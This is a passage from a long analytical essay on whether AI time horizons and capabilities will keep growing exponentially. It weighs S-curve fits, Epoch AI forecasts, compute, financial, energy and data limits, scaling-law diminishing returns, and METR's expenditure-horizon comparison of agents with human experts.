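The two-part model has not failed in the same way. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and only then flattens, so AI models from the spring of 2026 can't show which forecast is right. They are slight evidence against both. If horizons had grown from GPT-5's at the long-run rate, doubling every 207 days, the best model in February 2026 would have had a horizon of about 6.6 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was nearly double that.

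Even a sudden halt in growth would take time to detect. If the time horizon stopped growing on 3 July 2026, it would be half the exponential's value by late January 2027, which is at the edge of a typical METR confidence interval, and a quarter by August 2027. An S-curve slows gradually, so the gap would take longer to develop. To measure the gap, METR also needs enough long tasks and has to test models from before and after July 2026 on the same tasks.

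If horizons kept doubling through 2027, the two-part model as fitted would be wrong, but its supporters could keep the underlying idea by adding a third S-curve for whatever had sustained growth. The general claim that progress comes in S-curves is compatible with almost any data. Testing it requires specifying how many curves there are and when the last one flattens.

Ge and colleagues say that continued exponential growth is plausible and that they aren't offering a rigorous forecast of their own. They tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to, and their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's. They also say that their assumption that base and reasoning capability multiply still needs substantial validation, and that a fuller model would separate more than two components.

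The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a bolder title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract describes the same aim of showing how fragile exponential forecasts are, and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate them. The analysis supports that aim much better than it supports the new title.

### Four shapes, one record

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), a separate re-analysis, reaches a similar conclusion about fragility without predicting a plateau. Moss fitted four curves to METR's revised data, and all four fitted about equally well. The curves describe each model's ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of its horizon, so a straight line means exponential growth. The table shows when each curve predicts that a model will have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person a month.

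| Trend in ability | Mean crossing date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 |
| S-curve | almost never | – |

For a month-long task, the three shapes without a ceiling give dates within a year of each other, while the S-curve usually gives none, so whether there is a ceiling matters more than how fast growth is. For more distant targets, the speed of growth can matter more. For tasks that would take a person 125 years, the straight line gives July 2032 and the quadratic gives December 2029.

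Moss also points out that his intervals are too narrow because he treated METR's human times as exact. His power law allowed for growth slower or faster than exponential, and the fit to the data was faster. This is evidence against a slowdown already under way, but not evidence for or against a ceiling that models have yet to approach.

Moss's S-curve levels off in ability, whereas Ge and colleagues' simple S-curve levels off in minutes, and the two can have very different inflection points. If the horizon can double only twenty times and the number of doublings follows a logistic curve, doublings arrive fastest around the tenth and then become less frequent. But the horizon in hours grows by more each year until almost the nineteenth doubling. Anyone who claims that the inflection point has passed therefore needs to specify the scale.

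The tasks themselves could also make it look as if a plateau is starting when it isn't. Nguyen and Fithian leave open the possibility that difficulty for AI rises unusually steeply with human time on tasks longer than METR's current ones. If it does, the horizon will grow more slowly even while AI improves as fast as before.

### Epoch AI's test on unseen data

Testing curves on results they were not fitted to is a fairer way to compare them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

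The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earliest results and used each to predict what came next. They then added one result at a time, refitting the curves and making new predictions, until they ran out of data. They judged the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months. To check that the outcome didn't depend on how they selected models, they prepared each dataset in four ways, and their main conclusions were the same each time.

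Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described those three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact growth rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best.

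This is stronger evidence than a fit to past data, but none of the eight curves was an S-curve. The test could show that progress had sped up, and some of the curves could also have fit a slowdown, but it did not examine whether progress would eventually reach a ceiling. The reasoning line could be the steep middle of the S-curve that Ge and colleagues describe.

The result does weigh against a single S-curve for the whole METR series. On a logarithmic axis, a logistic curve can only become less steep, but METR's line became steeper around 2024. If that change was real, something new began to drive progress, as Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues both suggest, but a measurement artifact wouldn't support either account.

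### Did the benchmarks change instead?

The bend in 2024 may come partly from a change in what researchers were testing. Reasoning models appeared at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems. Reasoning models do best on these tasks, so the new benchmarks may have made progress look faster than the old ones would have.

Suppose models steadily gain 5 points a year in factual knowledge and 15 in reasoning. An index that gives knowledge 80% of the weight rises by 7 points a year. If new benchmarks raise the weight of reasoning to 70% in 2024, the index starts rising by 12 points a year, a sharp acceleration even though neither ability is improving any faster. The ECI isn't a simple weighted average, but its benchmarks also determine which abilities count most. Those released since 2024 also distinguish between models about one and a half times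 as sharply as older ones.

METR gives all its models the same tasks, but its suite also combines single-step tasks with longer tasks that have many steps. A small gain in accuracy per step matters far more on a long task, so progress would seem to speed up as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

One of METR's checks suggests that the two kinds do not fit well on one curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. The perfect results on short tasks made the fitted curve drop more steeply, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length.

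WeirdML is the closest thing to a control, because it is one benchmark with a stable set of tasks, and it showed no bend. Epoch AI's other explanation for this is that AI companies have not focused their recent training on work like WeirdML's, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. There is also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

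Both explanations fit the four results. The change in benchmarks probably explains some of the bend but is unlikely to explain all of it, since developers began training models in a new way at the same time and aimed that training at programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have seen the same acceleration. A better test would give every model since 2022 the same kind of task over a wide range of difficulty, from problems the oldest models could solve to ones the newest cannot.

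### Looking beyond the curve

Forecasters can sometimes work out a ceiling before growth slows. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of an epidemic, which can't infect more people than are susceptible. Someone who knows that number and how fast the disease spreads can predict the plateau while cases are still doubling. Similarly, an engineer could have calculated the top speed of the last generation of jet engines before any aircraft reached it.

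The post argues that forecasters understand only some of the process behind AI progress. They know how data centres work and what they cost to build, but not how long researchers will keep finding new methods when the old ones run out, or why larger models improve as predictably as they do. The post therefore falls back on the rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted, and argues that anyone who expects it to end sooner should explain what will end it.

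## Will finite resources flatten the curve?

A shortage of resources is the most obvious thing that could end the trend. AI needs chips, electricity, data and money, and a quantity that keeps doubling will exhaust any finite supply. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, uses the chessboard puzzle to show how quickly this happens. If you put one grain of sand on the first square and double the number on each square after it, you will use up the sand on every beach on Earth by the last square. Alberto argues that every exponential eventually meets a binding constraint, and that stacking S-curves only postpones the end because the supply of new curves is also finite.

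This argument applies especially to AI because its progress has relied on physical inputs that grew exponentially. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by almost ten million.

A ceiling therefore exists, but Alberto doesn't claim that it is low enough to stop AI before the crossing date. He grants that successive S-curves could sustain exponential growth for longer than humanity survives.

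Suppose the human line is a task that takes a month, or about 167 working hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so reaching the line would take 3.8 more doublings. The horizon would cross it in June 2027 if it doubles every 131 days, and in February 2028 if it doubles every 196 days. A resource limit that begins to slow growth in 2030 would not change either date.

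### Money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the world's AI computing. In spring 2026, they planned about $725 billion in capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). This spending covers long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the latest guidance at $720–740 billion and third-quarter spending at more than $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier.

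The table extends the 77% growth rate and assumes that world output stays at about $120 trillion a year.

| Year | Capital spending, four companies | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.9% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 5.9% |
| 2032 | $22 trillion | 19% |
| 2034 | $70 trillion | 58% |
| 2035 | $124 trillion | 103% |

After nine years, four companies would be spending more than the whole world produces. If the world economy grew by 5% a year, that would delay this point by less than a year. The growth rate has to fall, probably by a lot before 2030.

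Google, Meta and Amazon are already spending more than they take in. Their combined free cash flow, the income left after running costs and capital spending, was minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, so the four companies together spent about $27 billion more than they took in.

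LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the big data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and fall $163 billion short of cash. That upper figure is only about 59% above the four companies' guidance for 2026. Oracle, which also builds data centres for AI, expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

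Borrowing can fill the gap for a while. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of loans for chips and data centres that Anthropic will use. Anthropic's annualised revenue was under $9 billion when it announced the project. In the largest deal, a separate company borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on the rest.

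Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The case is good evidence that AI companies can raise tens of billions of dollars, but weaker evidence that they can raise trillions. The loans also depend on richer companies such as Google, which guarantees part of the rent on the data centres and whose own free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter.

### Why compute can grow while spending doesn't

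If the four companies stopped raising their spending, the amount of compute would still grow. The chips they buy this year add to the chips they bought last year, and AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Suppose purchases of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then goes flat. The table shows the total stock, ignoring chips that wear out.

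| Years after spending goes flat | Stock of compute | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | – |
| 1 | 1.8 | 78% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 57% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 47% |
| 4 | 5.8 | 42% |
| 5 | 8.1 | 38% |

An eightfold rise in five years is far less than the 98-fold rise the old trend would have brought, but it isn't a plateau. Developers can also train new models with the compute they already have.

The leading AI companies can also take a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of it at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Continuing to quadruple it would then require capital spending to more than double every year, from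 perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

### The physical limits to 2030

The main study of physical limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from August 2024. It estimates the largest training run that each scarce input would allow by 2030. The last column below adds the date when the largest run would reach each limit, assuming it quadruples every year from xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

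| Input | Largest training run by 2030 (operations) | Date at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³⁰ | 2028–2031 |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ – 5 × 10³⁰ | 2029–2032 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³² | 2028–2034 |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ – 1 × 10³² | 2031–2034 |

Latency is the delay while signals pass through a model and between chips. Larger models need more operations in sequence, so at some point adding chips no longer shortens a training run.

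Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030. Fourfold annual growth from Grok 4 would reach that size in late 2029. Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first, then chips. Its later study, *AI in 2030*, also finds that the trends can probably continue until 2030. It lists a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for an earlier slowdown.

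### Chips and memory

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI traced the shortage to two late stages of chip production: advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit, and the fast memory itself. It still expected enough production by 2030 to devote the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips to one training run, with a range of 20 to 400 million.

Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. New capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If the total stock also grows 2.5-fold a year and one company can use a tenth of it, that company will have 20 million H100 equivalents by mid-2028 and 100 million by the spring of 2030. Supply is therefore roughly on course for Epoch AI's central estimate. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the slowdown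 is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Demand for chips still exceeds supply, and the price of renting one rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Memory, at least, does not seem to have held back the running of AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The capacity figure accounts for memory and communication between chips, so these probably improved faster than arithmetic speed.

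### Electricity and grid connections

Electricity use grows more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a 2030 training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by starting from Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would need 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt supplies about 750,000 American homes.

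The largest data centres had about 1 GW of power capacity in 2026, and the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On that trend, a single site would have 2 GW by mid-2027 and 6 GW around the end of 2028. The low end of Epoch AI's range for electricity now looks too pessimistic, because it assumed that a developer could get only 2 GW by 2030, even across several sites.

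6 GW is only about 0.5% of American generating capacity, but getting that much power to one place quickly is difficult. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said that sites for 1 GW existed but that a site for 5 GW would be hard to find. The most recent American power stations of more than 3 GW took about five years to build. When Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a neighbouring nuclear plant, two utilities challenged the deal because they thought it evaded shared grid costs.

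Companies can avoid part of the problem by spreading a training run over several sites or building their own gas or solar plants. Epoch AI estimated that new plants would take three to five years and that by 2030 the power infrastructure for a training run would cost about 40% as much as its chips. Developers who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too, but they have to order it years in advance.

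### Training data

Text is the slowest-growing input. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words in 2024 and expected it to grow by 50% by 2030, or about 7% a year. Developers usually enlarge a model and its training data together, so the data they need grows roughly with the square root of compute. If compute quadruples every year, the data needed roughly doubles.

Images, video and audio could roughly triple the supply. Epoch AI estimated that developers would have between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, depending on how much of the data is usable and how many times a model can usefully train on it. The data needed grows with roughly the square root of compute, so this 50-fold range in data corresponds to a more than 3,000-fold range in compute. The dates for data in the table therefore run from 2028 to 2034. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post,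 argues for the early end, when growth in compute and the supply of natural text would both be running out.

### Time to build

Larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about six months, building a data centre one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory four to five. Investors who want to see returns before paying for the next expansion therefore have to wait longer each time. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

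By late 2026 this slowdown had not appeared at the leading AI companies. OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the forecast. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. The largest data centres have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. Microsoft, however, spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the planned $50 billion because other companies delivered computing capacity late. Epoch AI estimates that the longest waits begin when one company needs about $300 billion of compute, several times what OpenAI or Anthropic now spends in a year.

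Training runs have also been getting longer, by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. It expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027, since developers would rather start again with better methods than continue an old run. If training compute grows fivefold a year and longer runs supply a factor of 1.4, other sources supply the remaining factor of 3.6. Once runs stopped getting longer, compute would double every 6.5 months instead of every 5.2, unless developers added chips faster.

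### What a compute slowdown would do to the time horizon

Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", with more investment in better algorithms making up part of the loss. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out a larger effect. Their model has two equations:

horizon = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

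C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A · C is effective compute, which F converts into a time horizon. E is the compute researchers use for experiments. The constant λ measures how much experiments contribute to new algorithms, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as algorithms get better.

When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the second equation implies that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to compute's growth rate. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which is possible in the model only if their growth rates are proportional. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If researchers' labour also improves algorithms, and staff numbers keep growing as before, the horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead.

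As a partial test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family share the same algorithms. The logarithm of the horizon rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Their estimate implies that ten times as much training compute, with no change in algorithms, makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

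They then used OpenAI's own projection of its compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, a 50% horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month is delayed by seven years. The delay is longer for more distant targets because more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown. The table shows the same effect, starting from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 and assuming that the growth rate of compute halves at the start of 2028.

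| Task length | Doubling time before 2028 | Crossing date, no slowdown | Crossing date, slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 131 days | June 2027 | June 2027 |
| One month | 196 days | February 2028 | April 2028 |
| One year | 131 days | September 2028 | June 2029 |
| One year | 196 days | January 2030 | February 2032 |

The slowdown hardly affects the date for month-long tasks but delays the date for year-long tasks by nine months or two years. The delays could be longer, because the measurements of the two model families weakly suggest diminishing returns to compute. When Whitfill and colleagues included them, the delay in reaching a week-long horizon grew from two years to seven.

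Recent data fit the model less well. Horizons and compute both used to grow three- to fourfold a year, but *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, points out that horizon growth then sped up without a faster rise in compute costs. This suggests that the two aren't strictly proportional, so a fall in compute growth might slow horizons less than the model predicts. Whitfill and colleagues also assumed that AI researchers could not speed up progress without more compute.

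### Replacing one input with another

People usually answer the resource objection by saying that developers find a substitute when an input runs short. This has happened before in chipmaking, where engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for five decades, even though Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, said that "no exponential is forever".

Reinforcement learning is the clearest recent example in AI. A model attempts many problems and developers adjust it to make successful attempts more likely, so it learns partly from its own output instead of from more human text. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the speed-up since 2024 to reinforcement learning, because it started as a small part of training and developers could expand it much faster than their total compute.

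That advantage is temporary. Suppose reinforcement learning begins with 1% of training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold. Its share is 2.5% after one year, 16% after three and 98% after five, and after that it can grow no faster than the total. The post put the expected slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Kwa and colleagues likewise warned that training models to act as agents could be a one-time boost. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily, with no sign of a slowdown yet.

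Developers can also use AI models to generate synthetic training data. Epoch AI thought in 2024 that this could substantially increase the supply of data, but called this speculative and left it out of the limits above.

Better algorithms are the most general substitute because they get more out of every chip. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that published estimates differ by a factor of ten. It adds that researchers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data. A chip shortage may also slow efficiency gains, because in Whitfill and colleagues' model researchers find better algorithms by running experiments that need chips.

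## Do ever larger inputs buy ever smaller gains?

Even if developers get all the chips and electricity they want, progress could slow because each increase in inputs yields a smaller gain than the last. The main evidence comes from scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data or training compute.

Language models learn by predicting the next fragment of a text. Some prediction error is unavoidable, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The rest is reducible error, which in a typical scaling law falls as a power of compute:

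error = E + k · C^(−α)

E is the irreducible error, C is training compute and k is a constant. The exponent α sets how fast the reducible error, k · C^(−α), shrinks as compute grows. The table shows this for α = 0.05.

| Training compute | Reducible error remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 times | 97% |
| 5 times | 92% |
| 10 times | 89% |
| 100 times | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 71% |
| 1 million times | 50% |

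Halving the reducible error takes just over a million times as much compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰). If compute grows fivefold a year, reducible error falls by about 8% a year and halves in about eight and a half years. Total error falls more slowly. If a model's error is 3 and 2 of that is irreducible, halving the reducible part lowers the total only to 2.5.

The exponent of 0.05 comes from a 2020 OpenAI paper, which Ord examines in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). OpenAI's formula had no irreducible part, so halving the whole error, from 6 to 3, took a million times as much compute. Using the paper's other two formulas, Ord calculates that halving the error takes roughly 2,000 times as much data or 8,000 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. A later study, Chinchilla, found that error falls even more slowly than a power law, as it would if part of the error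 were irreducible.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord says developers have halved the error once by using a million times as much compute. He says a second halving would take another millionfold increase, and a third would probably be infeasible.

### Steady gains from exponential inputs

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes the same pattern more favourably in *Three Observations* (2025). He writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each tenfold increase in resources then adds the same amount of intelligence, so inputs that grow exponentially produce linear progress.

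How fast ability grows therefore depends on how fast the inputs grow. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, identify three sources of growth. Each year, computing power per dollar rises about 1.5-fold, investment in hardware rises 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Together, these multiply effective compute about 11-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold. The table assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points of ability.

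| What keeps improving | Growth in effective compute per year | Ability gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, investment and algorithms | 11.25-fold | 10.5 points |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5-fold | 6.5 points |
| Hardware only | 1.5-fold | 1.8 points |
| Nothing | none | 0 points |

Suppose human ability is 40 points above AI's. If all three sources keep growing, AI catches up in 3.8 years. If investment levels off after two years, it takes 4.9 years. If algorithms also stop improving at that point, it takes 12.8 years, because only cheaper hardware is still adding a little ability each year.

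Some forecasters expect human-level AI either soon or much later. Companies might reach it while they are rapidly buying more chips, but if spending growth slows first, progress slows too, and the wait could be much longer. *METR Time Horizons* reports that some people at AI companies used to describe their forecasts this way.

Newer ways of using compute show the same diminishing returns. When OpenAI released o1, it published charts of the model's accuracy on a mathematics contest for talented school students. Accuracy rose in a straight line as OpenAI used more compute to train the model or to let it reason for longer, but the compute axis was logarithmic. Ord points out that each equal gain in accuracy therefore required multiplying compute by the same factor. In computer science, needing exponentially more resources for linear gains usually indicates a brute-force method.

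*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) makes a similar case about reinforcement learning. Ord argues that most of its benefit comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. It also improves answers of a fixed length, but he thinks this improvement is too small to drive AI progress. On his account, further gains will increasingly require more compute each time someone uses the model, as well as more to train it.

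### Between linear and exponential

Exponential inputs give exactly linear progress only if ability is the logarithm of the inputs. Under a power law, returns also diminish, but exponential inputs still give exponential progress, at a slower rate than the inputs grow. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the error. With an exponent of 0.05 and no irreducible error, fivefold annual growth in compute raises accuracy by about 8% a year, doubling it every eight and a half years.

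Genewein and colleagues conclude that growth in effective compute could produce linear or exponential growth in AI's abilities, or anything in between. Abilities would grow tenfold a year if they rose in proportion to effective compute, but by a fixed amount each year if they rose with its logarithm. The researchers say nobody can give a definitive answer. Scaling laws have predicted results well over a limited range, but some simple ones have broken down.

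The time horizon falls between these extremes. By Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, described earlier, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.7 times as much compute. Returns still diminish, but far less severely than for prediction error, where a tenfold increase in compute cuts reducible error by only 11% when the exponent is 0.05.

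Diminishing returns on one measure therefore don't determine how fast another will grow. The million-fold figure is good evidence that reducing prediction error takes very large increases in compute, but it can't be used to calculate when AI will complete month-long tasks. That forecast requires the relationship between compute and task length, which Whitfill and colleagues estimated from only two families of older models.

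### What a smaller error is worth

Small reductions in error can accompany large improvements in what a model can do. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the one before, which by the formula cuts the error by only about 19%. Yet Ord describes a "very perceptible leap" each time, and says GPT-3 showed signs of grasping concepts that GPT-2 could not. He still considers these poor returns, since he thinks 70 times the resources ought to bring a perceptible improvement.

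Altman's case for continued investment depends on what the improvements are worth. His third observation is that the economic and social value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". Even exponential growth in value would cancel out the diminishing returns if it were fast enough. Suppose ability rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. If value doubles every 3 points, ten times the compute brings about ten times the value, so returns in money don't diminish. If value doubles every 2 points, the same increase in compute brings 32 times the value, and if it doubles every 5 points, only four times. Altman gives no data to show which of these rates is most realistic.

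Ord accepts that financial returns may grow much faster than technical measures of quality. If returns also grew faster than spending, he adds, that would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. He criticizes the progress made per unit of resources, but agrees that progress over time has been impressive.

At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, up 62% from September. In a survey, the median researcher was willing to give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. This suggests that the agents are very useful to them, but it doesn't show how much extra research the extra spending produced.

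A small gain could also be very valuable if it crosses a threshold. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a forum post, suggests that a single $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. A thousand of the cheaper queries would cost the same and might all fail. The post's author doesn't know whether such thresholds exist, and thinks logarithmic returns probably limit widespread use of expensive queries.

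### What a fixed budget buys

Efficiency gains let each dollar buy more. Altman, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, thinks the cost of a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues use a more cautious figure, a fourfold annual fall in the compute cost of a fixed workload. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Even if the most capable models stopped improving, many more people could afford what those models already do.

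Ord replies that better algorithms have not changed how steeply the compute required rises with quality. If each year compute grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. With an exponent of 0.05, the error then halves in about 5.6 years, rather than ten with compute growth alone, but each halving still takes a million times as much effective compute. However, he thinks a new kind of learning system could scale much better, since people become intelligent without reading the whole internet.

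Rising spending could also distort METR's trend. Ord points out that if the tasks AI can complete get three times longer each year and the cost of completing them also triples, AI stays equally competitive with people. But if the cost grows faster than task length, part of the trend comes from spending more per hour of task length, and AI becomes less competitive.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, finds no sign so far that larger inputs are bringing smaller gains. It estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. At $150 an hour, a 12-hour task costs $1,800 for a person and about $54 for a model. The model is much cheaper even after allowing for failed attempts. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI is becoming unaffordable, but it covers only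 tasks that models can already complete and doesn't show how much more they would achieve with a larger budget.

### People and agents on the same budget

METR's expenditure horizon, which bears on that question, is the budget at which people and AI agents achieve equal gains. METR (2026) measured it on the NanoGPT speedrun, the model-training contest described earlier.

To estimate what people's improvements cost, METR interviewed two volunteers who had set 25 of the contest's 82 records between them. They estimated that six of those records took 142 hours of work in total. Those six gave a combined speed-up of 9.8%, so each 1% took about 14 hours. METR also used an AI model to estimate the effort behind every record, then raised its estimates by 58% because they were lower than the volunteers'. METR based its figure of $2,500 per 1% on both methods.

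Returns on human effort fell early in the contest and then stabilised. Each 1% improvement initially cost about $200, because volunteers were mostly adopting techniques other researchers had already developed. Once those ran out, the cost rose to about $2,500 and stayed there while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR finds this stability surprising and doubts it would hold over a wider range.

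The agents started from a record set in March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds, so a 1% gain saved less than a second. Each agent had 32 graphics chips and up to $10,000 to spend over five days. METR then re-ran their solutions to remove gains due to chance. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

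The newer models kept improving as they spent more, but their returns were logarithmic, with each doubling of spending adding roughly the same speed-up. People's gains rose in proportion to spending. At $3,300, people and Opus 4.8 had both gained about 1.3%. At $10,000, people would have gained about 4%, compared with roughly 1.5% for Opus 4.8.

Even if an agent is better value than a person for the first $1,000, a company can't keep getting the same value by running it again and again. METR's explanation is that agents can find only some kinds of improvement, and once they have found the easy ones, they find little more in further runs. The contest's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to accept and singled out one by GPT-5.5 for praise.

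The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of what people's work costs.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it has probably underestimated human effort. Its figure omits about 500 hours that one of the volunteers spent over a year thinking and talking about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the 24 hours the two volunteers reported on average for the six records. Including this time could double the cost of human work and make the agents look considerably better.

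Other features of the test may also have lowered the agents' results. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup used them inefficiently, although it doubts that a better setup would change the horizons dramatically. The starting point already included some improvements by AI. By April 2026, METR (2026) had noted four records credited to AI agents. On the other hand, developers may have trained their models on this contest, which would make the agents look better than they are. METR tested only agents working alone, so the results don't show what people could achieve with agents' help.

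*RSIBench-Data* (2026), a benchmark of AI research on training data, also found that extra spending doesn't always help. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol raised a model's score from 8% to 16% by the time it had spent $45. After it had spent $69, its latest attempt scored only 13%.

### Newer models against experts

The Decoder noted that METR had not tested the newest models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark published in October, tested more recent models on eight AI research tasks. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts had the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one graphics chip. The best expert attempt at each task was the human baseline.

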